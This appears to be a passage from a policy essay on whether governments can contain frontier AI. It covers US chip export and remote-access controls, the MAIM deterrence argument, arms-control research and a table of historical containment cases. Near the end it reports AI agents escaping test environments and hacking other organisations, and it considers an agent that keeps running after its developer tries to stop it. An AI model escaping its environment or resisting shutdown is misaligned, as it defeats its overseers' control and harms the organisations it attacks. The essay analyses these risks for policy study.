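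That December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to judge each application separately, under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The text in the Federal Register sets these conditions, among others:

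- Sales to China must not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- China and Macau may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, for example, Nvidia could ship up to 200,000 to China. That limit would stop rising once Americans switched from the H200 to newer chips.

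Reported H200 sales to China were still low in July 2026, partly because of American conditions on the sales. Chinese officials had also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, partly to help domestic chipmakers, so the low sales don't show that the American controls were working.

### Controlling rented computers

Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. It is also suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026)). On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a data centre with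 a non-Chinese owner could still buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted remote access too. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides at least 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. One way to calculate a chip's score is to multiply the trillions of operations it does per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold.

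A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without triggering this licence requirement, but not 800. Two linked centres that each rented it 400 would also exceed the limit. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. H800s have about the same score as H100s, so that cluster would have been almost three times the limit.

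The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. The parties to some existing arrangements have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips for systems that recommend products or posts.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The commerce secretary judged chips in these countries more likely than usual to end up elsewhere, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls the rule the Trump administration's largest expansion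 of these controls so far. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling.

Enforcement will depend heavily on data centres investigating their customers, because customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips but can't see a Chinese company renting them through intermediaries. BIS expects exporters to keep records of each data centre's checks and to treat missing information as a warning sign. A company could still try to avoid the rule by spreading its work over several unconnected suppliers, although training one large model that way is difficult.

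The same rule removed the unenforced 2025 control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. The US government thus tightened its controls on chips but gave up its only general export rule on finished models. To stop foreigners from using a particular closed model, it would probably need another order like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Neither the 2025 control nor such an order would help with open-weight models, which the control exempted and which anyone can already copy.

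### What the gap between models can show

In autumn 2026 American companies still had the most capable models, which were closed, while the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that China's best models had trailed America's by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four months to fourteen. In October 2025 it had estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. The two figures cover different periods, and the second includes open models from American companies such as Meta. Both estimates are too old, in a field that moves this fast, to be a safe guide to the gap in December.

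To judge whether the chip controls succeeded or failed, we need to know how large the American lead would have been without them. Suppose the lead is now seven months. If Chinese companies with unlimited chips would have been two months behind, the controls added five months. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, because American companies started earlier and had more money, the controls added nothing. The controls could also have shortened the lead by pushing Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip.

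Comparing the periods before and after the controls doesn't help much. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first rule, so there is almost no earlier record of the current race. Chinese companies stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, so the controls never applied in full. They could also learn from American models by reading published research and training on the models' answers.

People who had to work under the controls give a better indication. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, though he may have wanted more help from his own government. His remark suggests that the controls caused real difficulties, but it doesn't show how much time they gained.

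The gap between the best models also doesn't measure how widely each country can use them. A company with few chips might train an excellent model but be unable to serve hundreds of millions of people or run a million AI agents at once. If AI shifts power mainly through widespread use, as Ding argues earlier technologies did, the controls could matter a lot even if the best Chinese model were only weeks behind.

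### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

Chip controls slow a rival down without attacking it. In March 2025 three Americans argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would go further if a rival came close to dominance. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI development at Meta. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

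Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would threaten its rivals in two ways. The state might succeed and be able to coerce everyone else, or it might lose control of the system, which could endanger every country. Since a rival could not accept either outcome, it would sabotage the project first. Each state can foresee this, so each should hold back. Hendrycks and his coauthors say the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They use this argument to oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, which China would notice and might try to stop.

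The argument follows the logic of Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a state gives up an investment because its rival would see it and attack. It differs from nuclear deterrence, where a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Here the state would have to strike first, based on a judgment about what a rival's research project would achieve.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that such projects are hard to observe. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what is running inside it, and a better algorithm might let a small project overtake a big one. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a bid for superintelligence would still need a lot of computing power and many staff, and that AI companies protect their secrets badly enough for spies to learn what they are doing. This reply works for today's projects, but it would be weaker if companies improved their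 security, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also want in order to keep dangerous models from criminals.

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised a second problem, which is that nobody knows where the red line is. AI improves gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is a single event. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja propose drawing the line at AI that improves itself with almost no human help, because its progress could accelerate too fast for a rival to respond. That is clearer than "superintelligence", but companies already let AI do part of their research, and two governments could easily disagree about when humans were contributing too little to count.

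The third objection is that sabotage could start a war, especially between nuclear powers. A government that feared an attack might also hide its project or hurry to finish it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree beforehand on a scale of responses that begins with limited ones, to build large data centres far from cities, and to allow some form of inspection. These steps would reduce the danger. But a limited response might delay a project only briefly, and states that trusted each other enough to allow inspections would have less need for threats.

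No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. That does not refute the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because sabotage might stay secret and successful threats would make it unnecessary. But there is no public sign of leaders holding back either. American and Chinese leaders have encouraged larger projects, and neither government has said that fear of sabotage limits its plans. They may think that no project is close enough to a decisive lead to provoke sabotage yet, but MAIM would then be a forecast, whereas "Superintelligence Strategy" presents it as a description of the present.

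### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also begun to discuss shared dangers. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, which might otherwise be mistaken for a deliberate attack by a government. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

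US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and keeping people in control of them. He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over chips unresolved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the report needs better confirmation before the agreement can count as a limit on either country. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as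 Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

Talking about risks doesn't limit who may build or use AI, so none of this is containment yet. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with modest agreements, including a hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they mainly wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, while a treaty on frontier AI would have to bind the two leading countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks such a treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

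### Answers to the four questions

The table leaves out MAIM and the US-China talks, because neither is known to have limited anyone's AI so far.

| | China's controls | The EU's AI Act | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the state try to contain it?** | Yes, in part. It restricts public chatbots, leading engineers' travel and some foreign ownership, while paying for AI to spread | Hardly. It can block a model but had only requested information by early December 2026 | Yes, from 2022, with a partial retreat in January 2026 |
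| **Did it control its own population?** | Mostly, for public services. It has less control over people who run open-weight models themselves | It did not try to keep frontier AI from Europeans | It stopped many direct sales by American chipmakers, but some chips still reached China through other countries |
| **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** | It kept Manus out of American hands, but Chinese companies give many of their models away | This was not the aim | Partly. Chinese developers had fewer advanced chips but still built strong models |
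| **How long did the result last?** | The chatbot rules have lasted since 2023. The travel curbs began in 2026 | The Commission has had its powers only since August 2026 | The controls have lasted four years, but nobody knows how much they delayed Chinese AI |

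## What separates the contained cases from the rest, and where frontier AI falls

American chip controls have lasted four years so far, a little longer than the US Navy controlled radio and a small fraction of the time England licensed its printers. The table compares these and the other cases.

| Case | Did the state try to contain it? | Did it control its own population? | Did it deny the technology to rivals? | How long did the result last? |
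|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Some of them, but not the Soviet Union or China | 80 years at home, 4 years for the American monopoly |
| English presses | Yes | Partly | No | About 165 years, with gaps |
| Ottoman presses | Probably | Apparently | No | Unknown, at most about 240 years |
| Japanese guns | Yes | Mostly | Not tried | About 250 years |
| British textile machinery | Yes, but only abroad | No, skilled workers left | No | Delays of at most 5 to 21 years |
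| Cryptography | Yes | Partly | Only American products | Strict export controls until 2000 |
| Libra | Yes | Yes | Not the aim | The project ended in 2022 |
| Bitcoin in China | Yes | Partly | No | Ban still in force, but the network recovered in six months |
| Steam and electricity | Rarely | In Austria, for a while | Rarely tried | In Austria, until 1835 |
| American radio | Yes, in wartime | Yes | Not tried | About three years |
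| The internet in the US | Hardly | Not tried | Not tried | Little to last |
| The internet in China | Partly | Mostly, for the uses it feared | Not tried | Since the 1990s |
| US orders to AI companies | In places | For 18 days | For 18 days | Only the military exclusion continues |
| US chip controls | Yes | Partly | Partly | Four years, with unknown effect |
| Chinese AI controls | Partly | Mostly, for public services | Hardly | Since 2023 |
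| The EU's AI Act | Hardly | Not tried | Not the aim | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

States seriously tried to contain the technology in ten of the twelve historical cases in the table. They fully controlled it at home in only three of those ten (nuclear weapons, Libra and wartime radio), and none of the twelve cases has a plain yes for denying it to rivals.

### Why ten out of twelve is not a frequency

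The five-sixths of cases in which states attempted containment can't be taken as the rate for all technologies that shift power. These are cases that people already argue about, largely because somebody fought over them at the time. Attempts at containment also leave more evidence than inaction does. A king who executes a printer leaves a trial record, while a ministry that lets farmers buy electric motors leaves very little that a historian would call a decision.

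Suppose that 100 technologies have shifted power and that states tried to contain 20 of them. Historians have written about 18 of those 20 attempts, but only 8 of the 80 technologies that spread without any attempt to contain them. Someone who reads all of this work will find 26 cases and see that states attempted containment in 18 of them, or 69%, when the true figure for all 100 technologies is 20%.

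Records can also mislead in the other direction. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, points out that technologies people considered and dropped usually end up as obscure footnotes, if anyone recorded them. People also tend to assume that an unbuilt machine would never have worked. The most completely suppressed technologies might therefore be the hardest to find. Nobody knows the size of either error, so there is no way to correct for them.

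The answer also depends on what counts as one case. Electricity takes up half a row in the table, although nearly every government had to decide what to do about it. Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies across nearly 160 countries. If each pair of country and technology counted as a separate case, cases of adoption would far outnumber cases of containment.

A single good counterexample counts against a claim about what states always do, no matter how someone found it. To judge what states usually do, we would need a fair sample of cases, and none exists.

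### Larger collections of cases

Several researchers have gathered more cases than this, each with a different rule for including them. The longest full list, in Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), has 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It includes a weapon only if someone tried to control it. A rough tally of their verdicts gives 28 entries with at least some lasting success and six clear failures. The other ten were short-lived, collapsed later, had mixed results or left no evidence either way.

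Nearly two-thirds of attempts at arms control succeeded, but states often gave up little. Scharre and Lamberth say that many of the successes involve weapons that are not very effective, and their list includes bans on putting weapons on the moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed. They also call arms control the exception among states. The success rate can still be high because governments are more likely to sign an agreement when they have some hope of keeping it.

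Some of the successes have also weakened since. In 2022 the list classed the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals as successful. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the latest of these treaties, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

Only four of the 44 entries give keeping political control as the motive, and these come closest to the containment claim:

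- The medieval Church's ban on the crossbow failed.
- Henry VIII's limits on who could own a firearm were short-lived.
- Japan's rules on guns lasted about 250 years.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which 42 countries restrict exports of weapons and dual-use goods, has had some success.

Maas searched more broadly, for promising technologies that anyone had delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt for any reason. He gives no total, but his examples include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. He concludes that restraint is more common than people expect.

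That may be right, but much of the restraint described in Verfassungsblog has nothing to do with a state protecting its power. For centuries, for example, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills because of a widespread but false belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

His survey and the list of 44 also share a doubtful case. Both say Japan banned guns or gun production for 250 years, which is close to the story that historians of Japan reject. Because both rely on the same old account, they don't confirm each other.

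AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses a narrower rule in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it might harm others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and eleven more it considers plausible. The three are nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance to reduce warming) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose.

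The main finding of AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that strong social norms can hold back a technology worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, especially when enforceable rules support them. According to the paper, American safety rules made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. The group is most unsure about which actors had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies. For example, a covid vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have earned little extra from it.

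The selection rule is a bigger problem for the containment claim than that doubt. The project selects people who held back out of concern for others, so a ruler who held back to protect his own power would not qualify. It is decent evidence that governments can stop something valuable, but little evidence about whether a threat to their power makes them do it.

### When inspection helps an attacker

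Weapons are expensive, so two rivals who agreed to build fewer would both be better off, yet they seldom agree. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk of inspections. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, which would address the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat. But the inspectors would also see things the state wants to keep secret.

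In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Inspections must be good enough to deter cheating. They must also reveal little enough about everything else that the monitoring state would not prefer to attack using what it has learned. A deal that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, cheating is a bad bet if

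[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state for staying honest, which the state loses once its cheating becomes known. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme.

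As a toy example, let λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The left-hand side is 2 + 8τ, so inspectors must catch at least 37.5% of unfinished programmes in each period. Now suppose that any inspection able to catch more than 30% would also show the other side how to destroy the country's air defences. The country refuses anything above 30%, so there is no deal. A sensor that revealed less about the air defences might raise that limit to 50%, and any level between 37.5% and 50% would then allow a deal.

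If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the model would always allow a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq's weapons programmes, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its programmes. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

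Between the wars, the major powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They never agreed to limit aircraft. A civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

The three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that share doesn't measure how often states agree or refuse. Coe and Vaynman give no count of agreements, and they picked the settings for variety, not at random. They make a good case that the problem is real and widespread, but a weaker one that it is the main obstacle.

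Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that verification matters only once both governments are open to a deal, which they did not seem to be when the piece was written. Vaynman's later book, from 2026, gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

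### Seven conditions and their exceptions

No condition in the next table explains containment by itself. If one did, states would succeed when it was present and fail when it was absent, but each condition has a case that breaks this pattern as well as one that fits it.

| Condition | A case that fits | A case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| A chokepoint | Nuclear weapons, which need material that only a few kinds of plant can make | English presses. The Crown could count presses at home, but smugglers brought in books from abroad |
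| Identifiable developers | Libra, which had named partners and a supervised bank | Cryptography. The NSA knew who the researchers were but could not stop them publishing |
| Visible activity | Ottoman presses, because officials could recognise Arabic type at a glance | Bitcoin mines, which use a lot of electricity but continued to run in China |
| Few civilian benefits | Nuclear weapons | Japanese guns. Farmers needed them, yet the limits on their use held |
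| Weak foreign competition | Japanese guns, until American warships arrived | Nuclear weapons, which Congress put under state control as the rivalry with the Soviet Union began |
| Legal freedom to act | The internet in China | Libra. American officials had no law against it and stopped it anyway |
| State ownership from the start | Nuclear weapons | The internet in the United States, which the government paid for and then handed to companies |

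Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and with only twelve historical cases, no statistical method could identify which conditions matter. Nuclear weapons make this harder because they combined a chokepoint, few civilian uses and government ownership, so nobody can say how well containment would have worked with only one of these.

Still, a chokepoint or an identifiable owner mainly helps a government control a technology at home, where it can send inspectors or threaten to revoke a licence. These conditions often do little to stop a foreign state with capable engineers of its own, as Britain found with cotton machinery and the United States found with the atomic bomb.

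The condition about civilian benefits also needs rewording, because a government can keep a good deal of control over a useful technology if it can permit one use and punish another. Japan did this with guns, and China has done it with the internet. The US government could do it with nuclear technology but not with encryption.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma that states want to limit a rival's military technology without losing valuable civilian uses. Containment seems to depend more on how easily officials can tell military from civilian uses than on how large the civilian benefits are. But this idea comes from the cases, so they can't also test it.

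A disaster might belong on the list too. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but it isn't sure whether such events cause restrictions or just give opponents an example to cite. The US government did not bring back its controls on encryption after the attacks of September 2001, which is a reason to doubt that disasters cause restrictions.

### Where frontier AI stands on each condition

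The concentrated chip supply chain is the best reason to expect containment. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* observed in 2023 that at several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies can do leading work. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia still hold such positions. In November 2026, the United States extended its controls on advanced chips from sales to rentals.

The developers are easy to find as well. When the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order in June 2026, two models disappeared from general use at once. But chip controls and orders to developers mainly affect future models and closed ones. After a company publishes a model's weights, anyone could be running it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American officials could not have stopped their release.

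AI development is only partly visible, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. According to AI Impacts, nobody could mistake a nuclear plant for something else for long, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. In this respect, AI is closer to interwar aircraft than to battleships. An inspector who could tell what the chips were doing might also learn a company's methods or see intelligence work on the same machines, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

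Civilian benefits make a technology much harder to contain. AI Impacts expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors agree. According to Verfassungsblog, states and companies found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. AI companies, by contrast, have had something to sell at nearly every stage.

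Officials can partly separate the dangerous uses of a closed model from the rest, because the company decides who gets a version with fewer safeguards. Users of an open-weight model, however, can remove the safeguards by retraining it.

Foreign competition is intense, and it has had the two effects the theories predict. The United States leaves its own companies largely free to build models while trying to keep advanced chips from China. China subsidises AI and restricts where its leading engineers may travel.

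Governments' legal freedom to act varies by country. An American court blocked the boycott that Hegseth ordered, but the export order took effect without any new law. Chinese officials face fewer obstacles, and the European Commission can block a model outright.

AI is nearly the opposite of the bomb in terms of state ownership. Private companies built the leading models, and governments depend on those companies for each new version. The Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic by replacing it, but it still depends on the industry.

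Under these conditions, a government can fairly easily restrict advanced chips or a particular closed model, but would find it hard to limit who has capable AI in general.

### The argument that AI will follow the bomb

For this argument to work, AI only has to resemble uranium in having a dangerous top tier that a government can separate from the rest, as Congress separated bombs from power stations in 1954. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of scarce chips, so a government could license those training runs and leave older models alone. Governments would have more reason to seek control as the models became more powerful. In 2026 most officials who worried about Mythos wanted to use it, but they might demand sole use of a successor that could disable a rival's defences.

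AI Impacts argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation destroys such a cluster, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. It cites nuclear power as an example. After American rules made nuclear plants uneconomic, research seems to have slowed worldwide, and countries that build new plants still use designs from before 1970.

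The most serious objection is that what counts as the top tier of AI keeps changing. A nuclear bomb needs much the same material as it did in 1945, but a capability that takes a frontier data centre this year may take far less computing power later. If the best open-weight models are still only about three months behind, as Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, a state that controlled the top tier would gain little time. That might satisfy someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that months could decide a war, but it is far short of eighty years of control.

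Nuclear power is also an easy industry to give up, since a country without it can burn coal or gas. A government that stopped its AI companies would have no obvious substitute, and its rivals would carry on. If AI did closely follow the history of the atomic bomb, the leading state's monopoly would last about four years, and its main rival would be the first to break it.

### The argument that AI will follow electricity

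Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. A rule such as "no gas" worked partly because everyone understood it. "No AI" would be more like a promise by nineteenth-century governments to fight without industry. Those governments would have had to decide whether a civilian railway could carry troops and whether a factory could make rifles. Much of what armies want from AI is ordinary, such as predicting when a truck will need repairs.

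A government that restricts such a technology gives up growth and military strength in many small ways, while its rivals do not. Governments will therefore buy and subsidise AI, and regulate the worst uses. Most of what they did in 2026 fits this pattern. The United States set up voluntary tests, China paid for wider use, and the EU sent out questions.

But governments did restrict particular products of the industrial age, including exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth think governments failed to restrict submarines and bombers because of how those weapons worked in war, not because states had trouble defining them. Governments can contain a few uses of a technology even as it spreads through the whole economy.

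Ownership is a bigger weakness in the comparison with electricity. The gains from electricity went to thousands of trades over decades, whereas a handful of companies control the leading AI models. Those companies could offer to find flaws in an enemy's computers, a service no power company could have offered. Some governments eventually broke up or nationalised their electricity companies, so AI could spread as freely as electricity did and its makers could still lose much of their independence.

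Electricity is a better guide than nuclear weapons to how most people and businesses will use AI, but nuclear weapons are a better guide to policy on chips and perhaps on a few of the most capable closed models. Libra and Ant Group seem to be better guides than either to what will happen to AI companies, because governments in those cases worried less about the software than about who would own something that large.

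### Speed, and systems that act by themselves

AI is improving faster than printing or electricity did, but that alone doesn't make the older cases useless. Governments can move quickly. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year after Hiroshima. Having a company to deal with can also help, and within about five months of announcing Libra, Facebook promised to wait for American regulators' approval. General rules take longer. The EU's duties for AI developers, for example, applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

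Under the theory of preventive action, a larger and faster shift in power gives a rival more reason to strike, so the theory already accounts for speed. But speed does make the length of past delays, given in the last column of the first table, a poor guide to what a delay would be worth now. America waited 21 years for a single machine, the water frame, while seven months in AI can cover several generations of models.

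AI differs more fundamentally in that it can act without a person. In every earlier case, a state that controlled the people also controlled the technology. A printing press, for example, could enter England only if someone brought it in. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. If an agent could keep running after its developer tried to stop it, a government could have complete authority over the company and still lack control of the AI. Whether that is possible is a technical question that the history of the bomb and electricity can't help answer.

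Such a danger could also change how companies deal with governments. Facebook's partners left Libra to protect their other business, and British machine makers fought the export ban because it cost them sales. An AI company that feared losing control of its system would have a reason to want the state's help. The old cases remain useful for judging how governments and companies will treat each other as long as people control the systems, which they mostly still do.

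Frontier AI might also require a higher standard of success. The risks of most past technologies grew with the amount in use (two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one), so partial control was worthwhile. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, controls as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.
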